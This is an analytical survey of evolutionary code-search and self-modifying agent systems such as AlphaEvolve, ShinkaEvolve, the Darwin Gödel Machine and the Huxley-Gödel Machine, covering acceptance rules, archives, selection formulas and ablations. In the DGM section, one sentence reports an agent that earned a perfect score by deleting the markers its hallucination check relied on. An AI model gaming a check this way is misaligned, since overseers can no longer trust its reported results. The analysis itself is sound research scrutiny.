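The user supplies the evaluator, a function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores, where higher is better. The user also marks the blocks of code that the language model may change. In the white paper's example, the evaluation function is outside those blocks, so the model can't change it.

Returning several scores is useful even when the user cares about only one. In the search for faster ways to multiply matrices, for example, the goal is to reduce the number of multiplications a method needs. This is a whole number, and most edits to the search program leave it unchanged, so AlphaEvolve also scores how often the program reaches its best result from different random starting points. An edit that raises this share from 2% to 10% is progress even if the best count stays the same. Novikov and colleagues suggest that several scores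 also help because programs that do well on different measures tend to have different structures, and showing the model a variety of them produces more varied proposals.

The user can also have a language model grade candidates on qualities that are hard to compute, such as simplicity, and can discard those that fail. This makes the acceptance rule less exact, because it now depends partly on another model's grades.

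AlphaEvolve's database combines islands with an idea from MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm that sorts programs into cells by some feature and keeps the best program in each cell. If the feature is length, a 40-line program with a score of 0.6 can survive alongside a 400-line program with a score of 0.8 because they are in different cells. Version B would likewise survive if it fell into a different cell from version A and disappear if they shared one, so the choice of features is part of the acceptance rule. Novikov and colleagues say only that their algorithm is "inspired by" this combination. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to encryption software, mentions program length and code complexity as features.

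The sources also differ on which programs enter the database. The white paper's pseudocode adds every scored child program, the caption beneath it refers to "promising solutions", and the encryption paper describes adding only top-ranked correct programs. The rule may well vary with the configuration.

### One candidate's path through the cascade

AlphaEvolve saves compute by testing candidate programs in stages of increasing difficulty, called an evaluation cascade. A candidate reaches each stage only if it did well enough on all the earlier ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine, covered in the next section, also tests in stages. The following example is invented, including its costs and thresholds.

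A user wants a program that searches for ways to multiply two matrices with few multiplications. For 4×4 matrices, the current program can find a method that uses 49 multiplications, the same number as Strassen's 1969 method. The model proposes adding random noise to the search to help it escape dead ends.

| Stage | Test | Cost per candidate | Candidates tested | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
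| 1 | 2×2 matrices, one starting point | 1 minute | 100 | 40 |
| 2 | 3×3 matrices, 10 starting points | 1 hour | 60 | 45 |
| 3 | 4×4 matrices, 50 starting points | 10 hours | 15 | 10 |
| 4 | All target sizes, many starting points | 90 hours | 5 | none |

The candidate can fail before any test begins. The model writes its change as a block of existing code to find and a block to replace it with. If the model misquotes the existing code, AlphaEvolve can't apply the edit, which wastes one model call. In stage 1, the candidate might crash because the noise has the wrong shape, which wastes a minute. This candidate runs, so it goes on to the next stage.

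In stage 2, the candidate must match the best known count for 3×3 matrices, 23 multiplications, from at least one of ten starting points. If the search has too much noise, it never settles, and the candidate is rejected after an hour. This candidate reaches 23 from two starting points. Stage 3 requires 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices from at least one of 50 starting points, and the candidate gets there from one. In stage 4 it finds a method with 48, and the database stores the candidate with its scores.

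The cascade uses about 660 compute-hours for the 100 candidates. Giving the full set of tests to each of the 60 that run would take about 6,060, roughly nine times as much.

The cascade discards some good candidates. If a program has a 2% chance of success from each starting point, there is a 36% chance that all 50 attempts in stage 3 fail and the program is dropped, even though it belongs in the final stage. A program that is slow on small matrices but excellent on large ones may never get past stage 2. Because the cascade is a greedy filter that discards programs before the database can preserve them, its thresholds should be lenient, especially at the stages that use the least compute.

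### AlphaEvolve's results and ablations

AlphaEvolve improved the best known method for multiplying matrices of 14 different sizes. For 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, it found the first method with 48 multiplications that also works when applied repeatedly to larger matrices. It made 15 successive edits to produce the matrix program. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

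Novikov and colleagues tested which components mattered on two of these tasks. On matrix multiplication, they compared the full system with five reduced versions: no evolution, no problem-specific context in the prompt, no evolution of the prompts, only a small language model, and permission to change only one function instead of the whole file. On the kissing number problem (finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one), they tested only the versions without evolution and without context. They ran each setting three times with different random seeds and concluded that every component contributes significantly. They published the results as curves without a table of scores, so the size of each contribution is hard to state.

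None of the reduced versions removes the cascade, the islands or the cells. The comparison suggests that building on earlier programs works better than starting from the same one each time, but it doesn't show whether AlphaEvolve's way of storing them beats a simpler one. The best numbers for islands are still FunSearch's two successes against none.

### Rejecting near-duplicates before testing them

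*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), an open-source system from Sakana AI, adds a check to the acceptance step before the evaluator runs. It converts the editable part of each proposed program into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar code, and compares it with the embeddings of programs on the same island. If the highest similarity exceeds 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different, and ShinkaEvolve rejects it if not.

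FunSearch's clusters also guard against redundancy, but they compare programs by score, which requires a full evaluation of each one. ShinkaEvolve compares the programs' text, which takes almost no compute and is therefore useful when evaluations take a lot. However, a tiny edit, such as one corrected constant, can greatly change a program's score while barely changing its text, so the comparison can mistake an improvement for a duplicate. ShinkaEvolve's second check, by a language model, should catch some of these cases.

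ShinkaEvolve also limits its archive to a fixed size and doesn't always build on the best program. One of its parent-selection rules, adapted from the Darwin Gödel Machine, gives program $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda (F_i - m)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + N_i}$$

where $F_i$ is its score, $m$ the median score, $\lambda$ a constant that sets how much scores matter, and $N_i$ the number of offspring it already has. A median program with no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. The best program, after nine offspring, gets at most 0.1.

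ShinkaEvolve's main test was to place 26 circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve had raised the record from 2.6340 to 2.6358. ShinkaEvolve beat that within 150 evaluations, where earlier systems typically needed thousands. Removing the duplicate check made the search substantially worse, while the language-model judge added only a marginal gain over the similarity threshold alone. When the search always chose the best program as parent, it started strongly and then stalled. Lange and colleagues ran these comparisons on a single packing problem and, like Novikov and colleagues, present the results as curves.

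*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another open-source island system. Under matched budgets, it beat both ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, on six of nine problems. It matched or surpassed AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine.

### Why exact evaluators make acceptance safer

A computer can fully verify the 512-string cap set by checking all 130,816 pairs of strings. For each pair, exactly one third string would complete a line, and the computer confirms that this string is not in the set. The check takes a moment and gives the same answer every time. If it passes, the set is a cap set of size 512, whatever process produced it.

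The acceptance rule for such a problem can therefore be simple. One evaluation is enough, because a lucky run can't inflate the incumbent's score. Picking the best of many runs is also harmless. FunSearch succeeded in 4 of 140 runs, which shows that the search is unreliable but casts no doubt on the result. By contrast, if the same agent were scored 140 times on a benchmark where a single run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best score would beat the agent's true score by about four points on average.

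ShinkaEvolve has been used with both exact and noisy scores. Besides packing circles, it evolved harnesses for GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, on the 30 questions of a 2024 mathematics competition, running each candidate three times. Chance differences between runs can give such a score a standard deviation of up to about five percentage points, so over 75 generations some harnesses probably won by luck. Lange and colleagues also tested the winning harness on the 2023 and 2025 competitions and with other models. It helped there too, which is good evidence that the gain was real. The circle packing needed no such follow-up because its score does not vary by chance.

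Randomness is only part of the difference, because a test may also cover only a sample of the problem. The cap set test covers the whole problem, so a program that does well on the test does well on the problem itself. In bin packing, another FunSearch task, a rule must fit items into as few containers as possible as they arrive. A rule always gets the same score on the same items, but the test items are only a sample. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore evolved rules on lists of 5,000 items and tested them on lists of 10,000. The rules from all ten runs beat the two standard rules, using on average 0.44% more containers than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.90% and 4.20% for the standard rules.

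Some of AlphaEvolve's engineering tasks fall between these cases. In one, it rewrote the rule that splits a large matrix multiplication into pieces for Google's AI chips (TPUs). The rule doesn't affect the answer, so accepting a bad rule could slow the calculation but not make it wrong. Running time varies with the shape of the matrices, and Novikov and colleagues used half of the shapes they had collected for the search and the other half to check the winning rule. Restricting what the model may edit, as FunSearch's skeleton also does, can make part of the acceptance decision exact even when the rest depends on measurement.

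Even an exact evaluator must be designed correctly. A computer search for matrix methods uses rounded decimals, so it can find a method that is only almost correct. AlphaEvolve's evaluator rules this out by rounding every entry to the nearest whole or half number before checking it. Experts who used AlphaEvolve spent months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that guided it towards valid solutions, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026). Customers of the commercial version, which became generally available in July 2026, also have to design their own evaluators, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*.

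### How far these systems improve themselves

FunSearch improves programs for outside problems with a fixed model and a fixed search procedure, so it isn't self-improving in any strong sense. AlphaEvolve is harder to classify because it uses Gemini to write its proposals and has also sped up Gemini's training. Its new splitting rule made one of the training calculations 23% faster on average and cut total training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues describe this as Gemini optimizing its own training process.

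Together, the two figures imply that the calculation took up only about 5% of training time. A 1% saving lets Google train the same model slightly sooner or a slightly larger one for the same money. It doesn't make the current Gemini better at proposing programs, and any benefit reaches AlphaEvolve only when Google trains a new model and puts it into the system. People decide on each of those steps, and Google's engineers also decided whether to put the rule into production. This loop is slow, and the gain per turn was small. Google DeepMind's progress report *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool in designing the next generation of TPUs, which would give it a second indirect way to improve itself.

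Ren and colleagues define self-improvement as an update that the system itself obtains and commits, either to its model or to the scaffold around it. The faster training doesn't meet that definition, because Google commits the update. A smaller feature of AlphaEvolve does meet it. The language model also writes instructions for AlphaEvolve's own prompts, and these instructions evolve in a separate database alongside the solutions. In one of the five ablations on matrix multiplication, disabling this feature made the results worse.

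*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes HADA, a system that evolves optimizers, which are programs that search for good solutions to numerical problems. One agent edits the optimizer's code, and a second agent edits both agents' instructions. HADA stores every new optimizer in a tree, including those that crash, but never picks a crashed one as a parent. To save compute during the search, it trains each optimizer for 5 epochs (passes through the training problems) and tests it in 5 runs. Only the final choice gets the full 20 epochs and 10 runs, so this more careful test plays no part in the selection.

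HADA scores the optimizers but has no separate test for the agents. In the published pseudocode, the agents' edits to themselves carry over to the next round whether or not the agents produced a good optimizer.

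## How the Darwin Gödel Machine builds and uses its archive

Like FunSearch, Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) fills an archive, but its archive holds coding agents, any of which may write the next one. The DGM stores agents almost regardless of their scores, but it uses the scores when it picks the agent that will make the next change.

The DGM's predecessor is ADAS, in which a fixed meta-agent writes every new agent. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also built an ADAS-style version of the DGM. In simplified form, the two differ by one line of pseudocode:

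```
child = parent.modify(parent)           # DGM
child = starting_agent.modify(parent)   # ADAS-style version
```

In the ADAS-style version, the starting agent makes every edit.

### From a failed task to a new agent

The starting agent consists of a frozen language model, a short prompt and two tools. On SWE-bench, the model is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One tool runs shell commands. The other views and edits only whole files, so the model has to rewrite the entire file to change one line.

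Each round begins with a parent from the archive and a record of its failures. In the paper's main text, the parent analyzes its own benchmark logs and proposes the next feature. In the appendix, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, does the analysis, because Zhang and colleagues found it better at reasoning than the other models available at the time. On SWE-bench, o1 receives the parent's source code, a GitHub issue the parent failed to fix, the log of the attempt, the faulty patch, and the official tests with their results.

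From this, o1 has to choose one improvement that would help on any code repository and describe it in the form of a GitHub issue. The parent receives that text as its task and implements the improvement in its own code, which produces the child.

The instructions to o1 also include advice from the developers, such as not to hard-code file paths in tools and to avoid endless loops in the agent's code. People therefore steer the search a little, although nobody approves individual changes.

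The agents never see the official tests during evaluation, but o1 does, so a change it proposes could put the answer to a task into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of this.

### Which children the DGM stores

Taken literally, the paper gives three different rules for which agents enter the archive. According to the introduction, the archive accumulates all generated variants. At the start of the method section, the system keeps an agent if it is "interestingly new", and an appendix on Darwinian evolution mentions adding "successful ones".

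According to the most specific description in the method section, the DGM stores a child if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, and discards it otherwise. The pseudocode follows the same rule. It scores the child, checks only whether the child is valid, and stores it with its score. It never compares the child with its parent or measures how novel it is, so a valid child that scores ten points below its parent still enters the archive.

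An agent can meet this condition with a low score, but many agents still fail it. Only 51.3% of the 80 agents generated in the SWE-bench run could edit code, so about 41 should have joined the starting agent in the archive. The DGM doesn't repair agents broken by self-modification, so any good idea they contained is lost unless o1 proposes it again.

A weak agent that still works is fairly harmless, because the DGM stores it alongside its parent. The system may waste a round if it picks the weak agent, but that agent never replaces a better version, whereas a bad improver can in the Self-Taught Optimizer. The archive also records which agent produced which.

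### How the DGM chooses a parent

The main text describes the choice of parent as roughly proportional to an agent's score and its number of children, which sounds as if having many children were an advantage. The formula in the appendix, which ShinkaEvolve later adapted, does the opposite. Agent $i$ receives the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(\alpha_i - \alpha_0)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i}$$

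and the DGM selects it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the agent's score between 0 and 1, and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the score increases. Zhang and colleagues set its midpoint $\alpha_0$ to 0.5 and its steepness $\lambda$ to 10. The second factor shrinks with every working child, which shifts the search towards less-explored agents. An agent with a perfect score can't become a parent.

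Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Score factor | Children factor | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.35 |
| Y | 40% | 1 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.134 | 0.48 |
| Z | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 1.000 | 0.047 | 0.17 |

X is the best agent, but Y is the most likely to be chosen as a parent. If none of the three had children, the probabilities of choosing X, Y and Z would be 0.61, 0.33 and 0.06. X would need ten working children before the DGM became more likely to choose Z, which has none.

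The same formula favors version B from the example at the start, even though B solved 18% of tasks and its parent A solved 20%. A already has one working child, B, so its weight is about 0.024. B has no children and a weight of about 0.039. With only these two in the archive, the DGM would pick B 62% of the time, whereas FunSearch would almost always pick A.

Because $n_i$ counts only working children, an agent whose children all break keeps its full weight. That makes sense if the failures were bad luck, because the DGM can try again. But if the agent's code is so tangled that most edits break it, the DGM will keep using rounds on it.

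The score factor also rises proportionally faster for weak agents than for strong ones. An increase in score from 20% to 30% multiplies the factor by 2.5, while an increase from 50% to 60% multiplies it by less than 1.5. As the archive improves, the choice of parent depends less on differences in score and relatively more on differences in the number of children. ShinkaEvolve's version of the formula avoids this drift by using the median score as the midpoint.

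### More tests for stronger agents

Scoring every child on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would be expensive, so the DGM tests each child in stages. It starts with 10 tasks, mainly to check whether the child can still edit code. If the child passes, it attempts 50 more. If it then solves over 40% of the 60 tasks and ranks among the top two agents in the archive, it attempts another 140, for a total of 200. Zhang and colleagues chose the 40% threshold as a rule of thumb, based on the noise they saw in early runs.

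Suppose a child agent solves 27 of the first 60 tasks (45%), and only one agent in the archive has done better. The child then attempts the remaining 140 tasks and solves 56, which gives it a lower but more reliable score of 41.5% (83 of 200). A child that solved only 21 of the first 60 (35%) would enter the archive with that score and no further testing.

The extra tests matter because a score on 60 tasks is imprecise. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points on 500 tasks, as assumed earlier, it would be about 4.3 points on 60 tasks and 2.4 on 200. An agent that solves 42% of the tasks on average would then miss the threshold about four times in ten. Missing it does little harm, because the agent stays in the archive with its 60-task score and can still become a parent. The DGM drops a child only if it fails the stage that checks basic editing, whereas AlphaEvolve can eliminate a candidate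 at any stage of its cascade.

Polyglot has only two stages, 10 tasks and then 50, and the threshold applies to the first 10. It looks too high for the early part of a run. The starting agent solved about 14% of Polyglot tasks, and if the first ten are typical, an agent of that strength would solve more than four of them less than 1% of the time. If the rule were applied literally, many early agents' chances of becoming parents would depend on scores from only ten tasks, where one lucky success adds ten percentage points.

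The selection of SWE-bench tasks is also narrow. Of the first 60, 35 come from Django, a web framework, and 25 from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. Of the other 140, 118 come from Django and 22 from Astropy, an astronomy library. The search therefore used only 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects, although Zhang and colleagues based the set of 50 on a smaller version of the benchmark whose creator intended it to be representative.

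The DGM gives scores more weight at later stages. If two working agents without children score 20% and 50%, the DGM admits both to the archive on equal terms, but it is more than ten times as likely to select the better one as a parent. When Zhang and colleagues pick an agent to report, they take the top scorer. A lucky score therefore can't keep another agent out of the archive, but it can get an agent chosen as a parent more often than it should be, and it can decide the final winner. Giving scores more weight helps only if they measure the right thing. In a side experiment on stopping the model from making up tool results, one agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the check relied on.

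### What 80 rounds produced

On SWE-bench, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 rounds, in a single run that took two weeks and cost about $22,000. If the DGM followed its staging rule, the 50.0% was measured on 200 tasks that were also used to guide the search. OpenHands with CodeAct, the strongest open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced by April 2025, used the same Claude model and solved 51.0% of those tasks. The DGM had roughly matched a hand-built agent after starting from one that could edit files only by rewriting them in full.

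On Polyglot, where o3-mini solved the tasks, the DGM's score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, moving it from below Aider, an established open-source coding agent, to far above it. Zhang and colleagues ran the Polyglot search three times, and the best agents averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The run they present in detail reached 38.0% on its 50 search tasks, slightly below that average, so they didn't pick out an unusually good result.

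The changes are the kind a programmer might make. The DGM added code to view part of a file by line number, to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best, and to consider earlier attempts when making new ones. One change leading to the best SWE-bench agent gave the agent its own acceptance rule. After each attempt, the code checks whether the patch is empty or changes only test files. If so, it restores the repository and tries again, up to three attempts in total.

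This check treats a file as a test only if its path begins with `tests/` or `test_`, or ends with `_test.py`. That works for Django and Sphinx, which keep their tests in a top-level `tests` folder. Astropy's test folders are spread throughout the package, so the check would accept a patch that changed only Astropy's tests as a valid fix. The flaw is small, and unsurprising given that nearly all the search tasks come from two projects.

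In the best agent's lineage, the agents created at iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but the line then continued to an agent that beat all its predecessors. Sakana AI, which developed the system with the University of British Columbia, describes such weaker ancestors as instrumental in later breakthroughs in its summary, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, and notes that simple hill climbing might have discarded them.

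Some of the dips in score may be noise, which weakens them as evidence for stepping stones. If a change had no effect, the child would still score below its parent nearly half the time on 60 tasks. But greedy acceptance would have discarded a lower-scoring child whether or not the drop was real, so the archive is useful even if no agent in the lineage was truly worse than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues also single out node 24, an agent in the archive that replaced the command for overwriting a whole file with one that finds an exact piece of text and substitutes another. If the text is missing or appears more than once, the command changes nothing and reports an error. Many later improvements build on this agent, which makes it a stepping stone in the ordinary sense. It is less clear whether it was one in the narrower sense of a version that scored no better at the time, since Zhang and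 colleagues present it as a key innovation and not as a low scorer.

The archive lets the DGM follow several lines of descent from the same agent. A greedy search that reached node 24 would have moved on to the first child that beat it. The DGM can return to node 24, though it does so less and less often as the node's working children accumulate and most new agents are built from its descendants.

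The archive also allows several attempts at the same idea. Another agent tried finer editing, with commands that changed a file by line or by token (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) and checked the surrounding context before saving. Zhang and colleagues note that different implementations of one feature can perform very differently. A search that tries each idea only once will drop some good ideas because their first implementation was clumsy.

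### How well the winners did elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues tested their best agents with models and benchmarks they had not used in the search. In each row of the table, the starting and evolved agents use the same model, so the difference comes from the scaffold.

| Search benchmark | Tested on | Model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
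| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The 40.5-point gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is larger than the gain during the search itself, and far too large to be due to chance. Part of it probably reflects a low starting score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the newer model, yet with the starting agent it scored slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The starting agent's crude tools seem to have held it back, and the evolved agent removed that limitation.

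The agent that the DGM evolved on SWE-bench also doubled the score on Polyglot, to 28.9%, nearly matching the 30.7% of the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. This is the best evidence in the paper that the search found generally useful improvements, since no Polyglot exercises influenced the SWE-bench run.

The gains in the last two rows, 1.3 and 1.2 points, are much less impressive. Each amounts to about three more exercises out of 225, which is well within the noise. Zhang and colleagues take these results too as a sign that the improvements carry over between models, but the results are equally compatible with no improvement.

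On Polyglot, replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the starting agent's score from 14.2% to 32.0%, slightly more than the 30.7% that the o3-mini agent reached after 80 rounds of self-modification. The search may have mostly found ways around weaknesses of o3-mini that Claude didn't share.

In a last test, the search used only Polyglot's Python exercises. The resulting agent did slightly better on Python and worse on other languages than an agent evolved on all the languages. It still clearly beat the starting agent and Aider on the languages left out of its search.

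### Whether a better coder is a better self-editor

Choosing parents by their benchmark scores relies on Zhang and colleagues' assumption that better coders are also better at modifying themselves. Sakana AI goes further and says the results demonstrate this. The DGM finished ahead of the ADAS-style version, which supports the assumption, but we can't tell from the final scores whether the highest-scoring agent at any given moment was the best one to make the next edit.

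The DGM assumes that agents that score higher on coding benchmarks are also better at modifying themselves. This assumption is fairly safe in one respect, because the parent receives each proposed change to its own code as a GitHub issue about a Python codebase, the same form that SWE-bench tasks take.

Deciding which feature to build is a separate skill, and the agent hardly uses it because o1 makes that decision. The o1 model stays the same from the first round to the last, so if the search stalls because its proposals are poor, improving the coding agent won't help. Zhang and colleagues mention that the agent could in principle take over the diagnosis. The benchmark score would then be a poor measure of how well the agent diagnoses problems.

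The assumption is weaker for Polyglot. Most of its exercises involve writing a solution in a single file, often in a language other than Python, whereas modifying the agent can mean changing several files of a Python project. The Polyglot search also used o3-mini to solve the exercises that determined each agent's score, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet to edit the agents.

Claude edits the agents, but the search favored parents that scored well with o3-mini. An improvement that helps only o3-mini therefore raises an agent's chance of becoming a parent without improving the next edit. The transfer results suggest that this happened to some extent. The evolved scaffold more than doubled o3-mini's score on Polyglot but added only 1.3 points to Claude's. On SWE-bench, which is closer to the work of editing an agent, it raised Claude's score modestly, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

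## Greedy selection and archives compared

Whether the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) needs its archive depends on how well it performs without one. Zhang and colleagues also ran three altered versions of the system and reported the best score of each.

| Version | Agent that gets edited | Agent that does the editing | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | Any stored agent, weighted by score and number of children | The same agent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
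| Greedy | The top scorer so far | The same agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed editor | Any stored agent, weighted as in the full DGM | The starting agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | The latest agent that can still edit code | The same agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive did worst by far, and the paper's main text uses this result as evidence that the archive matters. But this version is a poor test of greedy acceptance because it also ignores the scores. Each new agent replaces its parent as long as it can still edit code, even if it solves fewer tasks. On Polyglot, the system ended at 14.0%, where it started. *Hyperagents* (2026), which extends the DGM so that the self-improvement instructions can also change, has a no-archive baseline with the same limitation, since each new agent automatically becomes the next parent.

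The closest thing to a direct test of greedy selection against an archive is the greedy version of the DGM, which appears only in the appendix. It always edits the top scorer, as the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) does, and keeps the rest of the DGM unchanged. It scored 10.3 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points lower on Polyglot.

### Tasks, runs and money behind the figures

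The Polyglot scores come from 50 tasks, so the full DGM solved 19, the greedy version 15, the fixed editor 14 and the version without an archive 7. The DGM's four-task lead over the greedy version is small. On the noise assumption used earlier, the DGM would lead by that much about one time in eight even if the two were equally good.

The three full DGM runs on Polyglot make the gap more convincing. Their mean of 40.7% and standard deviation of 2.3 points are consistent with final scores of 19, 21 and 21 tasks. The greedy run's 15 is below all three, and its distance from their average is larger than the differences among them. But there was apparently only one greedy run. If the two methods were equally good, that run would still come last of the four one time in four. It would also lose on SWE-bench half the time, so the chance of both results is one in eight. The size of the gaps makes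 chance a less likely explanation than the rankings alone suggest, but one more greedy run on Polyglot would have added little expense and provided better evidence.

The SWE-bench figures seem to rest on different numbers of tasks. The full DGM's 50.0% is probably 100 out of 200, and the fixed editor's 39.0% fits 78 out of 200. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026), an independent analysis of the DGM's public logs, reports that the version without an archive peaked at 23.3%, which is 14 out of 60. The greedy version's 39.7% doesn't match a whole number of tasks out of 60 or 200, but it would fit 23 out of 58 or 79 out of 199 if one or two tasks returned no result.

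All these scores also come from tasks that guided the search. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the DGM's best agent solved 69 of 225 tasks (30.7%). If it solved the same 19 of the 50 search tasks again, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 28.6%. The same subtraction gives the starting agent 14.3%, so the search doubled the score on new tasks, a gain of about 14 points compared with 24 points on the search subset. Zhang and colleagues don't report a full-benchmark score for the greedy agent, so it is unclear how much of its 8-point deficit would remain there.

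On SWE-bench, the fixed-editor and no-archive versions also cost less to run, at about $10,000 each against $22,000 for the full DGM. There is no cost figure for the greedy version. Part of the difference arose because the full DGM produced more agents that could still edit code, about 41 against 26 in each of the cheaper versions, and testing each one on 60 tasks cost around $350. Better agents also cost more to run. But the comparison gave every method the same number of rounds rather than the same budget, and a developer with $22,000 could have run either cheaper version twice and kept the better result.

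### What the DGM's logs say about selection

Rong He studied the logs of the full, fixed-editor and no-archive versions on both benchmarks. The released logs don't include the greedy version, but they show what kinds of edits a selection rule can choose from.

Most edits had little net effect. In the full DGM's SWE-bench run, a typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. The average change from parent to child was 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Edits also weren't noticeably more likely to fix the failures that prompted them than other failures. Of 145 edits, 12 fixed the task whose failure the proposer had read, compared with about 16 expected if the choice of task had made no difference.

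He then simulated the SWE-bench runs with edits whose true effect was zero on average but varied as much as in the logs, using the DGM's own rules for choosing parents and storing children. The simulated DGM runs had a median best score of 51%, and the real run reached 50.0%. The simulated median was 44% with the fixed editor (39% in the real run) and 24% without an archive (23% in the real run). Selection among edits that are as likely to hurt as to help is therefore enough to produce curves like the published ones. The simulation took its settings from the same logs, so it can't rule out other explanations.

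It also indicates how much luck affects a single run. In 90% of the simulated DGM runs, the best score was between 37% and 65%. The greedy version's 39.7% is inside that range, so an unlucky run of the full DGM could have finished there. The three Polyglot runs had much closer scores, but three runs can easily understate the spread, and the benchmarks differ.

The logs also provide some support for greedy selection, because children inherit most of their parents' advantage. If one parent scored 10 points higher than another, its child scored about 6.5 points higher on average. However, He found no sign that better agents make better edits. The change in score didn't grow with the quality of the parent, and if anything shrank slightly. This casts doubt on the DGM's assumption that a better coder is a better self-editor. It also suggests another reason for the fixed editor's lower score. Agents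 that edited themselves produced more working children (41 versus 26), and the best of a larger set of random changes will usually score higher.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

In both the greedy version and the DGM, an agent's chance of becoming a parent depends partly on its own benchmark score. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) also uses the scores of the agent's descendants. On this view, a mediocre agent whose descendants do well is a better one to edit than a strong agent whose descendants stagnate. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) is named after the biologist Julian Huxley and his concept of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants.

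The quantity that the HGM tries to estimate is an agent's clade-metaproductivity, or CMP. For an agent $a$ in a tree of agents $T$, with a search policy $\pi$,

$$CMP_\pi(T, a) = E\left[\max_{a' \in C(T_B, a)} U(a')\right]$$

where $T_B$ is the tree when the budget runs out, $C(T_B, a)$ is the clade of $a$ in that tree, and $U$ is the share of tasks an agent solves. In words, it is the expected score of the best agent that this branch will contain by the end of the search. (This form assumes that the search can identify its best agent at the end.)

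Nobody knows this number during a run, so the HGM estimates it by pooling the test results so far:

$$\widehat{CMP}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed in the clade of } a}{\text{tests taken in the clade of } a}$$

In the invented example from the start, version A solved 10 of 50 tasks, its child B solved 9, and B's child C solved 15. C's estimate is 15 out of 50, or 30%. B's estimate includes C's tests, so it is 24 out of 100, or 24%. A's estimate includes the tests of all three versions, so it is 34 out of 150, or about 23%. B now ranks above A even though it solved fewer tasks itself.

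The HGM doesn't simply edit the agent with the highest estimate. It uses Thompson sampling, a method that chooses among uncertain options by drawing a random value for each and taking the highest. The HGM draws each value from the distribution

$$\text{Beta}\big(\tau(1 + \text{passes}),\; \tau(1 + \text{failures})\big)$$

which is centered near the clade's success rate and gets narrower with more tests. Before C exists, A's clade has 19 passes in 100 tests and B has 9 in 50. The HGM would then choose B a little under half the time at the start of a run, against 62% for the DGM. After C it would choose C about three times in four. The factor $\tau$ is the total budget divided by what remains, so it starts at 1 and doubles by the halfway point. This makes the draws less random and concentrates the search on the leaders towards the end.

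The HGM also spreads its tests over more agents. The DGM gives each working child 60 tasks straight away, whereas the HGM tests one agent on one task at a time. It chooses which agent to test next by using Thompson sampling again, this time on each agent's own results. It creates a new agent whenever $N^{0.6}$ is at least the number of agents, where $N$ is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, the HGM can have about 55 agents with an average of 15 tests each, while the DGM would have at most 13 agents with 60 tests each.

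At the end, the HGM returns the agent whose score distribution has the highest value at a chosen percentile. A low percentile favors an agent that passed 40 of 50 tests over one that passed 9 of 10. The paper sets the percentile to 1. Taken literally, this gives every agent the same value, so the experiments presumably used a different setting.

### The link to the Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the true CMP could act as a Gödel machine. They assume that only the final agent's score matters and that an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it is tested. They also assume that the prover has access to the utility function, that proofs use no resources, and that each self-modification uses one unit of a fixed budget.

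The proof is short. Under these assumptions, the Gödel machine holds only two agents at any time, a parent and its latest child, and must choose which to edit next. Each agent's CMP is the expected final score if the machine chooses that agent, so choosing the one with the higher CMP gives the highest expected final score.

The theorem shows that CMP is the right quantity to aim for, given its assumptions, but not whether the HGM estimates it well. The true CMP depends on the best agent a branch will ever contain, while the estimate is an average over the tests its agents have already taken. Wang and colleagues expect the gap to be modest because the HGM gives more tests to better agents, which pulls the average towards the best ones. The theorem also leaves out the computation needed to search for proofs, which was central to Schmidhuber's original argument.

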